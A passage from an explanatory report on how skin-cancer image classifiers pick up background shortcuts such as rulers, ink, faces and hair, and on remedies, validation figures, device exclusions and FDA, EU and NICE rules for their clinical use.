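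2. **Make a lesion mask.** The program averages two kinds of saliency map, after erasing the upper right corner, where HAM10000 images often have a ruler. It keeps the most important 40% of the pixels, tidies them into a single region and enlarges it slightly.

3. **Repaint the skin.** Pixels inside the mask stay as they are. Outside it, the program paints one of six skin tones, from very light to deep brown, with some texture and uneven brightness, and blends the edge. It repaints melanomas and other lesions equally often, so that artificial skin doesn't become a sign of either.

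4. **Retrain.** A new network learns from the originals and the repainted copies.

The stability check doesn't show whether a map is right, because a network that always relies on a ruler would give a stable map of the ruler. The check also uses a different kind of saliency map from the two used to make the mask. Attia and Mukherjee didn't test whether treating unstable images differently improves the result.

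The masks only roughly match outlines drawn by dermatologists, with an average overlap of 0.42 (the area both cover divided by the area either covers). A standard method that separates dark pixels from light ones reached 0.55, though the researchers expect it to do worse on dark skin. A poor mask can leave original skin in the picture or paint over part of the lesion.

#### Results on three test sets

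The first test set has 342 HAM10000 images, half of them melanomas. The second shows the same 342 lesions on repainted skin. The third has 100 real images of dark skin from the ISIC Archive, again half melanomas. The first two rows below are averages over five training runs, and the last is from a single run.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 82.7% | 83.6% |
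| Same lesions, repainted skin | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Real images of dark skin | 64.0% | 66.0% |

Repainting the skin lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and CAMEO's by 2.1. The study reports this difference as a nearly fourfold fall in background-driven errors. CAMEO did better on repainted skin in all five runs, but the gain varied from 1.8 to 13.2 points.

A separate test put 150 lesions on each of the six skin tones, for 900 images per network. The ordinary network's answer differed from its original one in 19.8% of the images, and CAMEO's in 5.4%. The gap between a lesion's highest and lowest melanoma scores averaged 0.25 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CAMEO. In one example, darkening the skin raised the ordinary network's score for a harmless lesion from 0.46 to 0.90, while CAMEO gave it 0.09. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a network that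 classified every lesion as benign would never change its answer, but the accuracy on repainted skin rules that out here.

The same program made the repainted images for training and testing. Unlike the ordinary network, CAMEO had therefore been trained on this kind of artificial skin and its blended edges, which may explain some of the gain.

The real images of dark skin are a better test of whether the benefit carries over, and on them the difference was only two images in 100. An ordinary network trained on the full, unbalanced dataset got 82% of them right, far more than CAMEO. On the 63 images that most resembled the training data, CAMEO's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary balanced network. CAMEO made answers more consistent when the artificial skin changed, but there is no good evidence that it diagnoses patients with dark skin more accurately.

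#### Random and flat backgrounds

In the first of two further experiments, Attia and Mukherjee used random backgrounds instead of realistic skin tones. The network got 81.6% of the repainted test images right, compared with 81.0% for the matching CAMEO run, a difference well within chance. Varying the background therefore seems to matter more than using realistic skin tones.

The second result comes from an early version that filled the background with a single flat colour. Accuracy was 78.7% on the original images but only 56.4% on repainted skin, close to guessing. The researchers think the flat colour became a new shortcut. The early version also differed from the final one in other ways. For example, only the final version treated both diagnoses equally, so flat backgrounds may have been more common with one diagnosis in the early version.

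CAMEO changed only skin tone, in dermoscopic close-ups, and nobody has shown that it makes a model less sensitive to faces or scalps. A version designed to do that would place malignant and benign lesions equally often on faces, scalps, hands and plain skin, at the right scale. The result with flat colour suggests that crude pasting could add a new shortcut. This would also train the network to ignore body site, so the clinic would again have to supply it separately.

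### Penalising the network for encoding the cue

The most laborious remedy leaves the images alone and changes what the network learns from them. The researcher adds a second output that tries to detect the cue, such as a ruler, from the same internal features that the network uses for its diagnosis. Training then adjusts those features to reduce

diagnosis error − μ × cue detection error

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, the features change in whatever way makes the ruler harder to detect. Meanwhile the second output keeps learning to detect it. This is called gradient reversal, and it is part of the method that Bissoto and colleagues tried in 2020, *Learning Not to Learn*. Another method, *Turning a Blind Eye*, pushes the second output towards giving every option the same probability.

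*Skin Deep Unlearning* argues that the 2020 conclusion was too broad. Bissoto and colleagues had penalised seven artifacts at once with a single method, so one penalty could have interfered with another. The later study started with one artifact at a time. To create a strong bias, the researchers removed benign images with ink from the training data and duplicated malignant images with ink, then did the same for rulers. They tested the networks on the 130 lesions from the surgical ink study, using the photographs with ink for the ink test and adding rulers to the unmarked photographs for the ruler test.

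| Method | AUC with ink | AUC with rulers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| *Turning a Blind Eye* | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Combination of the two | 0.949 | 0.958 |

All the methods helped, but none brought the AUC back to the 0.99 or more that the networks reached on unmarked skin. The best method differed between ink and rulers.

The researchers then tried to make networks ignore the type of camera, using image size as a stand-in for it. They tested five network designs on five sets of images. *Turning a Blind Eye* raised the AUC in 18 of the 25 comparisons but lowered it in all five comparisons that used one design. *Learning Not to Learn* raised it in only 10, so the disappointing 2020 result may partly reflect the choice of method.

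Someone has to label the cue in every training image. In this study, a program found ink by its colour and people checked the results. They labelled rulers by hand in a collection of 35,574 images. Faces would be easy to label because spotting one takes no medical training.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues use a second output of this kind to test whether a network relies on an attribute. In shortcut testing, they train many versions of a network that encode the attribute to different degrees, then check whether the unwanted behaviour changes with the strength of that encoding.

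For patient age, they trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings ranging from a strong penalty to a strong reward for encoding age. On chest X-rays, the average error in predicting age from a network's internal features could range from about 6 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to nearly 14, for one that always guessed the average. They also measured how much sensitivity and the false alarm rate varied with age. A negative correlation between this variation and the age prediction error means that networks with less information about age performed more evenly across ages, which is the sign of a shortcut.

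| Data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays, original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Chest X-rays, ages made to differ by 11 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Skin images, acne | −0.18 | 0.07 |

In the dermatology experiment, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the networks encoded age well and missed acne more often in older patients. Reducing the information about age made no clear difference, even though this pattern looks like a typical shortcut. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have included too few older patients with acne. If so, penalising age wouldn't help, but collecting more images of older patients might. A weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation of −0.18 is nearly as large as the −0.22 that Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut on the X-rays.

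The same design could work for faces. A researcher would train networks that encode the presence of a face to different degrees, then measure how much adding a face changes the log-odds in each. If the change shrinks as the networks encode faces less, a penalty is likely to help. This requires dozens of trained networks and labels for every image. The test shows whether a dependence exists but doesn't measure its size, so an insertion test is still needed.

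### Prompts and examples for multimodal models

A doctor who uses a commercial multimodal model can't retrain it, but can crop the photograph, state the body site and choose which solved examples to include in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues recommend matching the share of malignant examples to the share among the patients the model will see, both overall and within each group. The same rule can apply to backgrounds. With four malignant and twelve benign examples, for instance, faces could appear in one malignant and three benign examples, or 25% of each. The presence of a face would then provide no information about the diagnosis in these examples.

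Balanced examples don't guarantee equal treatment, as GPT-4o's different results for light and dark skin showed. A model may also have learned to link faces with benign lesions during its original training, and balanced examples may not undo that. The tester should therefore repeat the insertion test with several random sets of balanced examples, and once with none. Telling the model to ignore the background is also easy to try, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Janizek and colleagues report testing this.

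Developers may also be able to correct an open model while it runs. Janizek and colleagues suggest combining their concept directions with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it processes an image. For example, a program could subtract part of the direction for "neck" before the model gives its answer. They propose this only as future work, and a direction that represents faces might also carry information about body site.

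## Deciding whether to rely on a model for patients

The result of a background test is usually a shift in log-odds. Hospitals, regulators and doctors need to know how many cancers the model would miss because of that shift, and whether they could detect the problem from the maker's published figures.

### From a score shift to missed cancers

Suppose a model flags 90% of cancers, and the log-odds it gives them follow a normal distribution. The threshold for flagging is then 1.28 standard deviations below their average. If a face or scalp in the photograph lowers each cancer's log-odds by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 0.78 standard deviations below the average for those photographs, and the model flags 78% of the cancers in them.

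If 15% of all cancers are on the face or scalp, overall sensitivity is

0.15 × 78% + 0.85 × 90% = 88%

Out of 1,000 cancers, the model would miss 118 instead of 100. Of the 150 on faces and scalps, it would miss 33 instead of 15.

| Drop in score on faces and scalps | Sensitivity there | Overall sensitivity | Extra missed cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 85% | 89% | 8 |
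| 0.5 standard deviations | 78% | 88% | 18 |
| 1 standard deviation | 61% | 86% | 43 |

Most of the harm doesn't show in the overall sensitivity. In a study with 200 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%, so a true fall to 88% could easily go unnoticed. If 26% of cancers are on the face, as in Queensland, the half-deviation shift would still leave overall sensitivity at 87%.

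To apply this to a real model, the tester divides the measured shift by the standard deviation of the log-odds among malignant lesions. For example, a shift of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2 is half a standard deviation. A more direct method, which doesn't require a normal distribution, is to add the shift (here −0.6) to the log-odds of each known cancer and count how many fall below the threshold. The published results for OpenFlamingo-4B don't give the size of the shift, so neither calculation is possible from them.

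A downward shift in the model's scores on faces also reduces false alarms, so specificity would look better there than at other body sites. Low sensitivity with high specificity at one site therefore suggests a downward shift, which a lower threshold for that site might correct. If sensitivity and specificity are both low, a new threshold won't help.

### What to ask for

Before relying on a model, a hospital should ask its maker for:

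- sensitivity and specificity at each body site, with confidence intervals and the number of cancers at each one;
- the same figures for unedited photographs from the kind of clinic where staff will use the model;
- the background tests that the maker ran, including the cues, the controls, the size of each shift and the version of the model;
- the sites and types of image that the maker excludes, the share of patients this affects, and who will assess them instead.

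The number of cancers matters because sensitivity estimates for a single body site are often based on very few. If a model flags 18 of 20 cancers on the scalp, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 70% to 97%. If it flags 45 of 50, the interval is about 79% to 96%, which only just excludes the 78% in the example.

The main trial of DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion, probably included too few high-risk scalp lesions to measure the device's sensitivity there precisely. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, which reproduces the decision summary by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the device flagged 214 of 224 high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 95.5%. Only 50 of the trial's 1,579 lesions were on the scalp. If those were high-risk as often as the rest, about seven of them were high-risk. Even if the device flagged all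 seven, its true sensitivity on the scalp could be as low as 65%.

Results can also differ a lot between clinics. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts suspicious lesions for the National Health Service (NHS). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In two studies, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was similar, at 94.0% and 96.0%, but its specificity was 73.3% in one and 45.0% in the other. A hospital that planned its staffing around the higher specificity could get about twice as many false alarms as it expected.

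Monitoring a model after its introduction helps, but it is slow. Suppose a hospital receives 5,000 urgent referrals a year. At the 6% cancer rate that NICE gives for such referrals, about 300 patients have cancer. If 15% of them have it on the face or scalp, that is about 45 patients, and the half-deviation shift would add about five missed cancers a year. Those patients would have gone home with a reassuring result, so someone would have to trace them later through repeat referrals or cancer registries to discover the missed cancers. Skin Analytics collected data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services, but only 27,747 had both an assessment by a recent version of DERM and a final outcome that could count towards its sensitivity.

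### What device instructions exclude

Makers of skin cancer devices often exclude hairy skin. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) covers DERM, which analyses images for healthcare organisations, and SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026) covers a phone app that analyses images for the public. DermaSensor's *Device label* covers its light probe, and FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* covers Nevisense, which measures how a lesion conducts electricity.

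| Device | Hair | Other excluded sites |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | Lesions obscured by hair | Palms, soles, eyes, mucosal surfaces, under nails |
| SkinVision | Lesions covered by a significant amount of hair | Mucosal surfaces such as lips, skin folds such as eyelids, under nails |
| DermaSensor | Hairy areas, such as dense hair on the scalp | Palms, soles, ears, genitals, mucosal surfaces, under nails, within 1 cm of the eye |
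| Nevisense | Hair-covered areas | Palms, soles, genitals, eyes, mucosal areas |

None of the four makers excludes the whole face or a bald scalp. The two image-based products exclude hair that covers the lesion, but hair beside the lesion can also act as a cue. Both products' instructions would allow a mole on bare skin just below the hairline. The two probes take readings by touching the skin, not from a photograph, so they can't respond to a face in the background. Their makers may exclude hair because it gets between the probe and the skin.

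Skin Analytics warns users to keep pen marks, stickers and rulers out of the picture because they could affect the result. Before analysing an image, its DERM software checks that the image shows skin, is of the expected type and is not too dark or blurred. It doesn't check for hair or ink, so the person taking the picture has to.

NICE reports that studies of DERM left out 15.6% to 27.4% of lesions because of characteristics such as hair or an unsuitable site. In NHS use, about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for it. The published sensitivity doesn't apply to these lesions, and the hospital still needs a dermatologist to assess them.

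A product's instructions can also change faster than the evidence. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (August 2025) allowed only dermoscopic images. The 2026 version also allows ordinary photographs, and DERM can work from these alone if at least two pass its checks. Skin Analytics expects lower specificity when DERM uses only photographs, and recommends this only when dermoscopy is unavailable or the lesion is too large for it. The NICE review describes a version that analyses dermoscopic images, which rarely show a face. A hospital that uses ordinary photographs therefore needs new results for the face and scalp.

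DERM doesn't use the patient's age or the lesion's location, even if the hospital's software records them. Any adjustment it makes for body site must therefore come from the image.

It also matters which cases a dermatologist reviews. In the NHS pathway that NICE describes, a dermatologist reviews lesions that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer, while patients with a benign label can leave the urgent pathway without a review. SkinVision sends pictures to a panel of dermatologists when its app indicates a risk of cancer. Both arrangements can catch false alarms, but if a visible face lowers a melanoma's score, a dermatologist is less likely to see the picture.

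### Rules and reporting guidelines

The most detailed requirements on body site are American. An FDA order that took effect on 24 April 2026, published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), covers software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess suspicious lesions. The maker has to:

- show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it;
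- reach at least 90% sensitivity for lesions that are likely to spread, or justify a lower figure on clinical grounds;
- test a representative range of ages, body sites and skin types, and analyse the results by relevant risk factors;
- print sensitivity, specificity, confidence intervals, results for clinically relevant subgroups and known limitations on the label.

The 90% minimum applies to the device as a whole, not to each body site. If 15% of the relevant cancers were on the face or scalp, a device with 78% sensitivity there and 92.2% elsewhere would still pass. The subgroup results could show the difference, but the order doesn't set a minimum number of cancers per body site. It requires tests of precision under "challenging use conditions" and of compatibility with particular cameras, but not specifically a test that changes the background.

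Most of the FDA's outside advisers thought there was too little information to move these devices into a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved them anyway, but added requirements such as monitoring after sale, which it can waive if the earlier data are strong enough. The order doesn't cover screening, triage or use by the public. DermaSensor, which is for doctors without specialist training, is classified separately.

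In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to state a device's intended patients, its performance and any reasons not to use it. The regulation covers all medical devices and sets no minimum sensitivity for skin cancer. SkinVision, which sells under this regulation, tells users that accuracy may vary with age and the location of the lesion but stays "within the acceptable range". Its instructions give only overall figures of more than 90% sensitivity and 89% specificity, so a buyer would have to ask what the acceptable range is.

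The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Their test data must reflect the setting where they will be used, and their instructions must include performance figures for specific groups where appropriate. These requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

In the UK, NICE allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics and hospitals collect more evidence. It requires regular monitoring, and a professional has to review the results of patients with black or brown skin. The 2025 guidance lists accuracy in these patients among the evidence to collect, but doesn't mention accuracy on the face or scalp. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept its recommendations. NHS England also advises hospitals, in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, to consider having a clinician check DERM's results when they first introduce it, and says they can move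 to automatic use once they are confident in how it works locally.

A hospital could keep having a professional check benign results on faces and scalps until it has enough local data. NICE cites an estimate that professional review could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But reviewers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, which removes much of the time saved.

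CLEAR Derm, a checklist that an ISIC working group issued in 2022, is the main guide for published research on dermatology image classifiers. Researchers who follow it describe how they took the images, which artifacts appear in them, the patients' characteristics and skin tones, and any testing on outside data. A study can meet these requirements without testing how a model responds when background content is added or removed, so a completed checklist doesn't show that faces have no effect on its predictions.

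### From public collections to hospital photographs

Good results on public images can be a poor guide to results in a hospital. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on three public collections and on 5,811 hospital inpatient dermatology cases with 46,405 photographs. Each model had to suggest up to three diagnoses. The table shows how often these included the correct diagnosis for GPT-4.1, the commercial model, and for MedGemma-4B, which did best of the four open models when given only photographs.

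| Images | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Hospital, photographs only | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Hospital, with the referring doctor's notes | 38.9% | 28.8% |

The researchers used a language model to mark samples of up to 2,000 cases per collection, and its marks agreed closely with those of dermatologists on a smaller set.

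Jiang and colleagues suggest at least three reasons for the gap. The hospital had more severe and complex cases, especially drug reactions. Many cases had a wide range of possible diagnoses. The photographs also varied in lighting and framing, and often showed several lesions and distracting backgrounds. Background cues are only part of the third reason, and the researchers didn't edit any photographs to measure the effect of background cues.

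Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases but less than 20% of each public collection, and most of the models did worse on severe cases than on others. This difference in case mix can't be the whole explanation either, because MedGemma-4B's accuracy still dropped at the hospital even though it did about equally well on severe and other cases.

Dermatologists also rated a small sample of the open models' answers. When MedGemma-4B was wrong about a hospital case, its description of the skin scored about 1.2 out of 5 for useful detail, compared with more than 4 when it was right. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to pick out the relevant features of the disease. A distracting background, a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar rash could each contribute to that.

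Isolating the background's effect would require cropping the same hospital photographs to the affected skin and rerunning the models. The patients' diagnoses would stay the same, but cropping would also change the magnification, which would need its own control. The results still wouldn't show how many skin cancers the models miss on faces, because the original test covered skin disease in general.

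All five models are older than today's best ones, so the gap may now be smaller. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, tested a newer medical model on dermatology patients at Yale New Haven Hospital. After they adapted it to the task, it did better than the other models they compared, but a higher average doesn't show whether the background still affects the answers.

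### Do the reasons matter if the results are good?

Some researchers think it is more important for a hospital to know how well a model works than how it works. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. On this view, a model that finds 92% of cancers on faces in a large, independent study is safe to use on faces, even if it responds to hair. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining a model's answer are too unreliable to justify decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation instead.

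In the same year, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee drew the opposite conclusion from their study of COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. A shortcut can also work at an outside hospital, so good results there don't prove that a model uses signs of disease. They argued that researchers should examine a model's reasoning before anyone uses it on patients. Lee and DeGrave later examined the reasoning of five skin cancer classifiers in the audit.

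Validation can miss the effect of one background feature when another offsets it. In a hypothetical case, a face lowers a model's log-odds of cancer by 0.5, while sun-damaged skin raises them by 0.5. In a study of older patients, most people with facial cancers also have sun damage, so the two effects cancel out and sensitivity on the face is 90%. At a clinic with younger patients, less sun damage is present to offset the effect of the face, so the model misses more facial cancers. A validation study could reveal this if it included enough young people with cancer on the face, but few studies would. An insertion test with a few dozen lesions could reveal it before the clinic opened.

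The insertion test measures the effect of one cue, but it can't show how many cancers the model finds when all its cues act together in real photographs. It also covers only the cues that somebody thought to test.

The relative weight of validation results and evidence about why a model makes its predictions depends on how closely the clinic will resemble the study. If trained staff take dermoscopic close-ups with approved cameras and the software doesn't change, a large validation study with results by site is the better guide. The reasons for the model's predictions matter more when patients send in their own photographs, when doctors write their own prompts, or when the maker updates the model every few months. No validation study can cover all those combinations, but a hospital that knows how the model responds to faces at least knows which changes to worry about.

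If the validation results and the background tests conflict, the hospital shouldn't average them. Low diagnostic sensitivity on the face is a reason not to use the model there, even if every background test found nothing. If the model responds strongly to faces but has good validation results, that is a reason to limit its use to patients and cameras like those in the study, and to test again when either changes.

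### Checking a single patient's photograph

A doctor who suspects that the background has affected an answer can take a second, closer photograph that leaves out the face or hairline and compare the results. Staff should also wipe off ink, remove stickers and move loose hair away from the lesion. If hair still covers the lesion, DERM and SkinVision are unsuitable, and the patient needs an in-person examination.

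Comparing photographs with and without a face only works if the model gives stable answers. SkinVision warns that photographs taken in quick succession can produce different results, and tells users to see a professional when this happens. In a test of the DermaSensor probe on 64 lesions, repeat scans agreed on 95% of positive results but only 46% of negative ones, according to Innolitics. Cameras may be more or less consistent than the probe, but a single pair of photographs isn't enough to separate the effect of a face from ordinary variation.

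Two photographs from each distance are more informative than one. Suppose the wide ones score 0.40 and 0.43 and the close ones 0.58 and 0.61, with a threshold of 0.5. The change in distance probably raised the scores, though the cause may be the larger lesion rather than the missing face. If the wide ones instead score 0.40 and 0.59, the model is too unstable for the comparison to show much about the effect of distance.

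With a multimodal model, the doctor should word the prompt the same way each time, start a new conversation for each photograph and leave out any suspected diagnosis. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis in 47% of cases when the referring doctor's notes suggested possible diagnoses, compared with 32% when they didn't. But of the cases it had got right from photographs alone, it got 23% wrong when given notes with suggestions and 33% wrong when given notes without them.

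When a model gives different answers for two photographs of the same patient, it is safer to act on the more worrying answer, although this will cause more false alarms. If the model has a specificity of 80% on each photograph and its errors are independent, referring every patient with at least one positive result lowers specificity to 64%. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors across photographs of the same patient, so specificity would usually fall by less.

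Agreement between the two photographs' scores is much weaker evidence than disagreement. The same redness, skin tone or hair across the lesion may sway both scores, or the model may be wrong about the lesion itself. A close-up also removes legitimate information about where the lesion is on the body. Two low scores therefore don't justify cancelling a referral that the doctor would have made without the model.
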